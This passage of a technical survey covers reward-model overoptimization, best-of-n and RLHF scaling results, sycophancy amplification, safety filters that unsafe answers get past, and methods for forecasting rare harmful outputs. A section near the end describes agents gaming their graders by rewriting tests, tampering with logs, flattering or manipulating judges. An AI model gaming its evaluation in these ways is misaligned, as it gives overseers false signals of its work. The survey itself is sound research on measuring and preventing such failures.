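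The paper also reports that, on individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but incorrect answers had the larger spread. Including the cases where incorrect answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread, incorrect scores were more spread out about 80% of the time. If all the scores were normal, selection would eventually fail on all of those problems. Yet with four of the reward models, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising slowly at $n=8{,}192$. The failures may come at larger $n$, they may affect too few problems to lower the average, or the larger spread may come mostly from low scores.

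### Every reward model has a highest score

Strictly speaking, no ordinary reward model has a heavy-tailed score. It accepts only texts up to some maximum length, and there are finitely many of those, so its score is bounded and can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a score effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

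One of their training experiments shows that training can go wrong even when the proxy score has a maximum and so isn't heavy-tailed by the strict definition. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, and treated a reward model's score as the true value. The proxy score was this value plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which put a maximum on the proxy score. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy score passed a billion, although the software was adjusting the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target.

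### From a light-tailed score to a light-tailed error

The theorems about selection concern the error, but researchers usually observe only the score. If the error $X$ is independent of the true value $V$, the score $S=V+X$ satisfies

$$P(S>x)\ \ge\ P(V>-c)\,P(X>x+c)$$

for any $c$. A heavy upper tail in the error would therefore make the score heavy-tailed too, so a light-tailed score rules it out.

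This argument fails if the error depends on the true value. Suppose that the damage outputs cause follows a power law, and that a grader ignores damage and gives normally distributed scores. The error then includes all of the damage, so it has a heavy tail even though the scores have a light one. Selecting for high scores does not make the damage worse in this case, because the two are unrelated. Kwa and colleagues mention that a score can be light-tailed when both the value and the error are heavy-tailed, and consider this unusual. It seems less unusual for grave harms, because a reward model may be unable to express how severe they are.

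If harm is a yes-or-no label worth one point, the score and the error never differ by more than one point, so their tails are of the same type, and a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error. But the errors may still be more spread out for harmful outputs than for harmless ones, which is enough for harmful outputs to eventually get the top score as more outputs are sampled.

### The tail changes with the model that writes the answers

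The distribution of scores depends on both the reward model and the generator. Starling's scores looked normally distributed for a chat model's texts and ambiguous for random tokens. For three of the six reward models in the *Tail Competition* tables, the scores of incorrect answers on the MATH benchmark had a longer low tail when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and a longer high tail when Pythia-12B did.

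Training changes the generator, so a tail measured beforehand may not describe the scores afterwards. Faria and Smith show that if the base model's scores are exactly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has normal scores with the same standard deviation and a mean that is $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher. With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the mean rises by five points and the KL divergence from the base model is 12.5 nats. The base model exceeds this new mean once in 3.5 million outputs. A sample of 16,000 almost certainly contains no score that high, so it cannot show whether the tail is still normal there.

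### Profit, engagement and other kinds of grader

The results above come from reward models. A language model that gives marks from 1 to 10, or a rubric that awards a point for each checklist item, has a fixed maximum score and produces many ties. The chance that the top-scoring output is harmful then depends on the harm rate among the outputs that share the top mark, as it does with a pass-or-fail checker.

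Heavy tails are more likely when the score measures real-world outcomes. Kwa and colleagues point to financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed, and warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error even if today's reward models do not. Engagement could also be heavy-tailed if a few posts attract most of the views. A heavy tail in profit is not a problem in itself if the developer wants profit. But if the developer cares about a trading strategy's long-run average profit and scores it on one month's, the error is that month's luck, which is heavy-tailed. The top-scoring strategy out of thousands may then be a mediocre one that had a very lucky month, or one that takes risks the developer would have forbidden.

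### Harmful and harmless outputs need separate tails

None of these studies compares the upper tail of scores for harmful outputs with that for harmless ones. The closest comparison is between correct and incorrect answers, but most incorrect answers are harmless. When harmful outputs are rare, a light tail in the combined scores is weak evidence that the scores of harmful outputs also have a light tail.

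Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, harmless scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow a Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A sample of 16,000 outputs contains about 16 harmful ones, and 88% of the time it has no score above 5. From such a sample, a researcher would probably conclude that the tail is normal. But about 90% of outputs that score above 4.8 are harmful, and the top-scoring output out of 100,000 is harmful more than half the time.

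A developer could collect harmful outputs faster from a less cautious model. But the tail of the score distribution depends on which model generates the outputs, so these outputs might score differently from the rare harmful outputs of the model the developer plans to use.

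## What have experiments on overoptimization measured?

Most experiments on overoptimization measure the average true value of the selected outputs and track how it changes as selection or training gets stronger. This is easier than comparing the tails of harmful and harmless outputs, which requires many harm labels.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues established the standard design for these experiments in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every level of selection, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then used the gold model to score the answers that each proxy selected.

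GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters generated the answers. The best-of-$n$ experiments eventually used values of $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Gold scores were scaled so that unselected answers had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but its gold score was only $-0.34$, a pattern typical of overoptimization. But best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold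 model also makes errors, and this kind of experiment counts them as true value.

### Two fitted curves

Individual questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The average gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gold score of $a^2/4b$, and reinforcement learning at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ with a gold score of $b\,d$.

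For illustration, take $a=1$ and $b=0.3$ for best-of-$n$. The average gold score then peaks at 0.83 when $d=1.67$, which corresponds to 2.8 nats or about 43 samples. A developer who stopped at $n=10$ would get 0.76, losing less than a tenth of the possible gain. Past the peak, the score falls to 0.66 at $n=1{,}000$, 0.16 at $n=60{,}000$ and zero at about 180,000 samples.

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.4 when the divergence is 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at 55 nats. In general, the gold score returns to zero at four times the divergence of its peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

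Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and the formula's prediction held. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They also warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the base model, since its slope there is infinite.

At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less improvement than best-of-$n$ and had also done less damage. Much of its divergence goes into changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. At the same average proxy score, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak. The difference at equal divergence fits the earlier finding that the same number of nats can produce different harm rates under the two methods.

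### What the parabola implies about the top scores

The best-of-$n$ curve is closely related to the tail of the proxy scores. If those scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average winning score is close to $\sqrt2\,d$. (The approximation is 5 to 10% too high for $n$ between 2 and 60,000.) Substituting this into the fitted curve suggests that the average true value of outputs with proxy score $s$ is roughly

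$$\frac{a}{\sqrt2}\,s-\frac b2\,s^2.$$

The linear term is what an ordinary correlation between score and value would give. The quadratic term is a penalty that grows as scores become more extreme. With $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, true value is highest at a score of about 2.4, which fewer than one output in 100 exceeds. It drops below the average for unselected outputs at a score of about 4.7.

The growth of the proxy scores also gives some evidence about their tail. The winning score grows roughly in proportion to $d$ if the tail is normal, like $d^2$ if it is exponential, and faster still if it is a power law. For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues found growth that was close to proportional and curved slightly downwards. So the proxies probably had light tails, at least on average over prompts, but the true value still fell.

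Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because it only makes the true value rise more slowly than the score, as in the earlier toy model. Gao and colleagues attribute the linear term partly to this effect, and the downward bend mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

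### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every proxy size, and only $b$ changed.

More training comparisons also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't.

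The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also has its own limit on each update, which seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

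They also worked out what might happen if a developer stopped $k$ times on the way, collected new comparisons and trained a new proxy. If each round covers a distance $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the total gold score is

$$k\times\frac dk\left(a-b\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

In the example with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, four rounds would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.4 to 3.2. This large predicted gain rests on an untested assumption, and the paper notes that the formula must break down when the rounds become too short.

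### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with a penalty whose strength controls how far the model moves. Since there is no proxy score to exploit, one might hope that DPO would avoid overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against human-written ones. The win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Under weak penalties, it often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first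 pass over the data. The win rate fell most for the smallest model, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the 2022 curve, so the data don't show which of those two formulas is right. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had almost no relation to its win rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of a low win rate.

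### Accuracy that rises and then falls

On mathematics problems, researchers can measure true value by checking outputs against the correct answers, so they don't need a gold model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) combines such experiments with a theory of how far best-of-$N$ can fall short of a good policy.

Their bound on the shortfall is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's outputs.

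The term grows because best-of-$N$ can concentrate on the outputs where the reward model is most wrong. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's average error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the average squared probability ratio. For best-of-$N$ without ties, that average is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. With scores between 0 and 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the bound on the winner's average error is about 0.71 at $N=100$.

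Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow about this fast, because the errors sit on outputs that are rare under the base model and get high scores. A small $\varepsilon$ does not prevent this. They also show that even with the best possible $N$, the guaranteed loss for best-of-$N$ shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in general, while a method that penalizes large probability ratios can achieve a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$.

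The experiments used 20,000 sampled answers to each problem and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy at $N=8{,}192$, relative to the base model Phi-3-Mini, in per cent.

| Benchmark | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | $-5.6\pm1.1$ | $4.1\pm1.1$ | $12.1\pm1.0$ | $13.1\pm1.0$ |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | $-5.6\pm5.5$ | $7.6\pm6.1$ | $25.4\pm6.1$ | $16.2\pm6.4$ |
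| MATH | $3.3\pm4.0$ | $15.4\pm4.3$ | $41.7\pm4.4$ | $21.7\pm4.2$ |

With OASST on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew. For Phi-3-Mini, it ended below the accuracy of a single random answer. The earlier argument about harm and the base rate showed that independent error can't cause such a drop, so OASST's errors must depend on whether an answer is correct. The three larger reward models still gave a benefit at 8,192 samples, but results at a single $N$ don't show whether accuracy was higher at a smaller $N$.

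### When there is only one peak

A developer who finds a peak wants to know whether a higher one follows. The shape-transfer theorem guarantees that none does only when the average true value changes direction just once as score rank increases. This condition is stronger than the one Khalaf and colleagues proposed, but one case in their experiments satisfies it by construction. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the proxy score equal to the true value everywhere except at the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value.

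Even when only the top 5% of answers had this defect, best-of-$n$ did worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. From about 50 samples onwards, the softer rule's picks had a true value about 10% higher. That threshold makes sense, because the top-scoring of 50 answers comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. For some proxies, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and measured true value with a larger reward model. In some runs, the true value rose and then collapsed. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, the best choice was not to select.

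### How much optimization a dataset can support

None of these results gives a rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the average true value can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2rM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value and $r$ is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The theory treats the true values of different answers as independent normal draws.

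The bound combines two limits:

- **Divergence.** For any $t>0$, a policy within $K$ nats of the base model can raise the average by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the limit given earlier for normal proxy scores, now applied to the true value.
- **Data.** The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2rM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because the true values are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer. At best, then, the policy picks the highest of about $2rM$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2rM)}$.

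The paper also shows that comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers gets close to the bound. This uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. When $M$ and $K$ are large, the gain is below the bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$.

If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests keeping $K$ near $\log(rM)$, so doubling the data justifies raising $K$ by about 0.7 nats.

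Beyond that point the bound is flat, so it does not predict a fall in the average true value. With the ideal proxy used in the proof, more optimization never lowers that average, so any fall must come from a real reward model using the comparisons less well than the ideal proxy would.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true value. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The measured outcome was the highest average true value at any $n$, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a line in $M$. When random errors changed a third of the labels, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained between 94.7%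 and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, under both best-of-$n$ and an idealized form of RLHF.

This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence that it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the error-free case, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range of $M$, although the error-free results for the larger proxies did favour the square root.

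The theory also fits the experiment only loosely. None of the test prompts were in the proxies' training data, so the theory, taken literally, sets $r$ to zero and rules out any gain. Reward models do, however, generalize from one answer to similar ones. The paper uses $r$ to represent that ability but doesn't measure it.

### An average can hide a rise in harm

All these curves show averages, and a harm can become several times as common without visibly changing an average. In the running example of two normal distributions, the harm rate rises from 0.10% for one draw to 0.29% for the best of 1,000. Suppose that selection also raises the average true value of harmless outputs by one standard deviation, and that each harmful output has a true value ten standard deviations below the original average. The overall average still rises by 0.98 standard deviations. The harm rate would have to reach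 about 9% to cancel the gain.

With 128 test prompts and one winner for each, a harm rate of 0.29% means less than one harmful winner on average. A harmful winner might also go undetected, because a gold model trained on preferences can give a harmful answer a high score.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that the average true value on 1,000 film-review prompts improved as the number of samples grew from 1 to 32. But the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 to 210.

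The count excludes unacceptable answers with low proxy scores, and selection leaves fewer winners with low scores. The total number of unacceptable winners may therefore have fallen even as the number that the proxy rated good went up. But the doubling is the relevant result for a product that shows people only the answers its reward model accepts. The unacceptable answers in this count were poor rather than dangerous.

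### Counting agreement with false beliefs

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) counted how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, which is closer to harm. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

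On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward model scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that did not. Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-$N$ with a different model, which was not told to agree or disagree. As $N$ grew, the top-scoring answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the model after RLHF also agreed with users more often than the version before it.

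An average over all prompts would have mixed a rise with a fall, and might have shown very little.

The experiment also bears on whether a developer can test a reward model on harmful outputs written on instruction. The instructed answers came from a different model, yet their scores correctly predicted the direction of change. The prediction used average scores, which can be estimated from a few dozen samples per prompt, and did not require fitting a tail. It may fail under much stronger selection because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores could reverse the direction.

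Sycophancy is easier to study this way than a rare harm. When training is weak, their theory implies that the rate of a behaviour changes by about

$$p(1-p)\times\frac{\text{difference in average score}}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and the difference is between answers with and without the behaviour. If the fraction is 0.2, a behaviour with a base rate of 50% rises by five percentage points. One with a base rate of 0.1% rises by 0.02 points. Both rates move in the direction the scores predict, but detecting the smaller change would take millions of labelled outputs.

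### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Developers often screen candidates for safety before choosing among them, partly because a reward model for helpfulness can favour unsafe answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, shows unsafe answers with high helpfulness scores and low safety scores. Meta therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a version of best-of-$N$ in which a safety model rejects some of the $N$ candidates and a reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when the chosen answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

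Their main theorem bounds the probability of this without assuming any shape for the tails. Choose any score $t$. Let $A$ be the share of the base model's outputs that are safe, pass the filter and score above $t$, and $B$ the share that are unsafe, pass and score above $t$. The winner is certainly unsafe if at least one of the $N$ candidates falls in the unsafe group and none in the safe one, which has probability

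$$(1-A)^N-(1-A-B)^N.$$

Swapping the two groups gives the probability that the winner is certainly safe, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound on the chance that it is unsafe. For example, if $A$ is 0.1% and $B$ is 0.5%, the chance that the best of 500 is unsafe is between 56% and 97%. Trying other values of $t$ can narrow the range. The calculation needs only two counts at one threshold, but both require labelled outputs with high scores.

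They also show that a filter and a reward model can have low average error and still fail. In their example, the base model has only two possible outputs. The unsafe one appears with probability $\epsilon$, passes the filter and gets the higher score. The root-mean-square errors of both models are proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so they are small when $\epsilon$ is small. But the top-scoring output is unsafe whenever the unsafe output is among the samples, so the harm rate reaches the any-harm ceiling.

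In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that safety hacking became more common as $N$ grew. They split its probability into the chance that any unsafe answer gets through the filter and the chance that such an answer then outscores every safe one. The second chance rose with $N$ and drove the increase. If safety were unrelated to the score, an unsafe answer would have to outscore more safe answers as $N$ grew and would do so less often, so the rise suggests that some unsafe answers had unusually high scores. They found the same pattern with a different safety filter.

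This comes much closer to measuring $H_n$ than a curve of average gold scores does. By contrast, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) counted harmful samples without any selection. It found that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful queries with one answer drawn per query, and to 74% with 10,000.

### When the model can affect its own score

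In coding and agent training, the way a model gets an undeserved score can itself be harmful. Wang and colleagues group these exploits by their target. A model may exploit surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery, produce reasoning that only looks valid, or manipulate the judge. An agent with tools can also change the environment in which it is graded, for instance by rewriting the tests its program must pass or by tampering with logs.

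A gold reward model that reads only the final text can detect padding and flattery, but it may be unable to detect that an agent rewrote a test. When an agent does this, its actions help determine the score, so the grader's error is no longer a fixed property of each output. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture deliberate manipulation, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the fitted curves may stop holding once models are capable of it.

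## Can rare harmful outputs be forecast directly?

Experiments on overoptimization examine which outputs a score selects. A developer can also ignore the score and estimate how often the model produces harmful outputs. The any-harm probability, the chance that at least one candidate output is harmful, is an upper limit on the harm rate after selection. This limit is only useful when harm is very rare, and measuring very rare harm by sampling requires drawing and labelling a very large number of outputs.

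An early comparison by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024, tested methods that need fewer model runs than direct sampling. They used language models with one to four layers and inputs made of random tokens. Instead of harmful outputs, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually find no cases. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. They outperformed activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and extends its tail.

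Importance sampling fails, however, if the search finds no input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that its estimates often fall to zero for the rarest tokens. They also found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. An activation method that tends to overestimate usually did worse than other methods when both kinds of error counted equally, but could outperform them when underestimates counted much more, as they would for a serious harm.

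### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never produced a harmful output may still have a small probability of doing so. Jones and colleagues measure this elicitation probability for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to forecast the riskiest prompt among many thousands:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$.
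2. Take the ten highest scores. For the $i$-th highest of $m$, estimate the share of all prompts that score above it as $i/(m+1)$.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, to these ten points by least squares, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts above $\psi$ and the slope $a$ is negative.
4. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ prompts, set $S=1/n$, which gives $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$. Convert this back into a probability, $\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

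The first step converts a probability of one in a million into a score of $-2.6$, 1% into $-1.5$ and 50% into 0.4. The score has no upper limit, so extending the line never produces a probability above 1.

A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues justify this by arguing that the highest scores should follow the Gumbel distribution. That isn't enough, because the highest scores from a normal distribution do too, and a normal distribution's tail isn't exponential. The better argument for the line is that it often fits the data.

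Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts, and the line through the ten highest scores has $a=-4$ and $b=-16.26$.

| Number of prompts, $n$ | Score $\psi_n$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $-2.91$ | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | $-2.34$ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | $-1.76$ | 0.3% |
| 90,000 | $-1.21$ | 3.5% |

The evaluation would probably contain no harmful outputs, but the forecast for 90,000 prompts includes one prompt that produces a harmful output 3.5% of the time. With best-of-100 sampling on that prompt, the chance of at least one harmful candidate is 97%.

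Ten points don't determine a slope very well. A standard approximation gives this slope a standard error of about 45%. A line through the middle of the same points gives a forecast of 13% instead of 3.5% if its slope is $-3$, and 0.6% if its slope is $-5.5$.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked four Claude models for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, using up to 100,000 prompts per topic. To reduce the compute needed for elicitation probabilities, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores $\psi_i$, which makes $-\log p_i$ log-normal.

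| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest prompt, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of prompts above a risk threshold, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In a separate result, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the baseline hardly improved.

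Another set of forecasts estimated the probability that at least one output is harmful when one output is drawn for each prompt. Forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

A smaller test was based on counting the answers that contained a telltale keyword, among at least 100 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. The elicitation probabilities were much higher in this test, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

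Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to reach the true tail. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the evaluation, and always drew the evaluation prompts and the larger set from the same source. But real users may adapt their prompts to the model or start using it for something new.

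*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. Each prompt's risk was the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, even when the tail is exponential, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast tends to be too low. It can also be far too low if the evaluation lacks a rare kind of prompt. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion user prompts will include about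 a hundred.

No way of drawing the line solves that last problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error on a large training set, and block any change that would raise a prompt's risk. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold on new prompts. But the training set has to contain some of the rare prompts, so a developer can't use this method to prepare for a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

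### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost with importance sampling, this time over a model's outputs instead of its inputs. It draws outputs from an unsafe variant of the model, for which harm is common, and weights each one by how much likelier it is under the original model. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the original model, $R(x)$ its probability under the variant, and $y_i$ is 1 when sample $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

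$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Q(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\,y_i.$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant gives those same harmful answers 20% of the time. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0005. Among 500 samples from the variant, about 100 are harmful, and their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

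To build the variant, the paper shifts the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely. A stronger shift produces more harm, but also outputs the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the weights erratic. The paper therefore blends the variant with the original model, and uses a tenth of the prompts to choose the blend and the strength of the shift.

On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs. For example, 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But direct sampling used 10,000 outputs per prompt, and the comparison left out prompts where none of those outputs were harmful, so it gives little information about accuracy for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

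The estimated probability of a harmful answer can also change greatly with the wording of a request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the paraphrase, out of 25, most likely to produce a harmful answer. The paraphrases were not designed to get around the model's safeguards. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely give harmful answers on that topic.

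To predict the risk from unseen prompts, the paper pooled 7,725 paraphrases and used a random 30% as evaluation prompts to predict the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that the riskiest of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were reliable, but the test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups. The paper used the observed shares instead of fitting a tail, so it could not predict a risk higher than the highest in the evaluation.

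### Mixing a safe model with an unsafe one

Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses an unsafe variant but doesn't reweight its outputs. It mixes the two models at every token,

$$\log p_w(\text{token})=w\log p_{\text{original}}(\text{token})+(1-w)\log p_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{token})+\text{constant},$$

so that $w=0$ gives the unsafe variant and $w=1$ the original. The developer measures the harm rate at several values of $w$ where harm is still common, fits a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends it to $w=1$. If the rate is 30% at $w=0.4$, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8, the line predicts 0.03% for the original model.

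In a test with Qwen3-4B, this method and direct sampling were each used to pick out the prompts that produce harm at least once in 100,000 tries, among prompts that had produced none in 100. This method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many outputs. However, a method can rank prompts well even if its estimates of their harm rates are all wrong by the same factor.

One objection is that the two models may cause harm in different ways. Suppose the original model overwrites a user's files once in 100,000 tries and deletes them once in a million, while the unsafe variant nearly always deletes them. As $w$ falls, deletions become common but overwriting does not. The line then follows the deletion rate and predicts that the original model causes harm about once in a million tries, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

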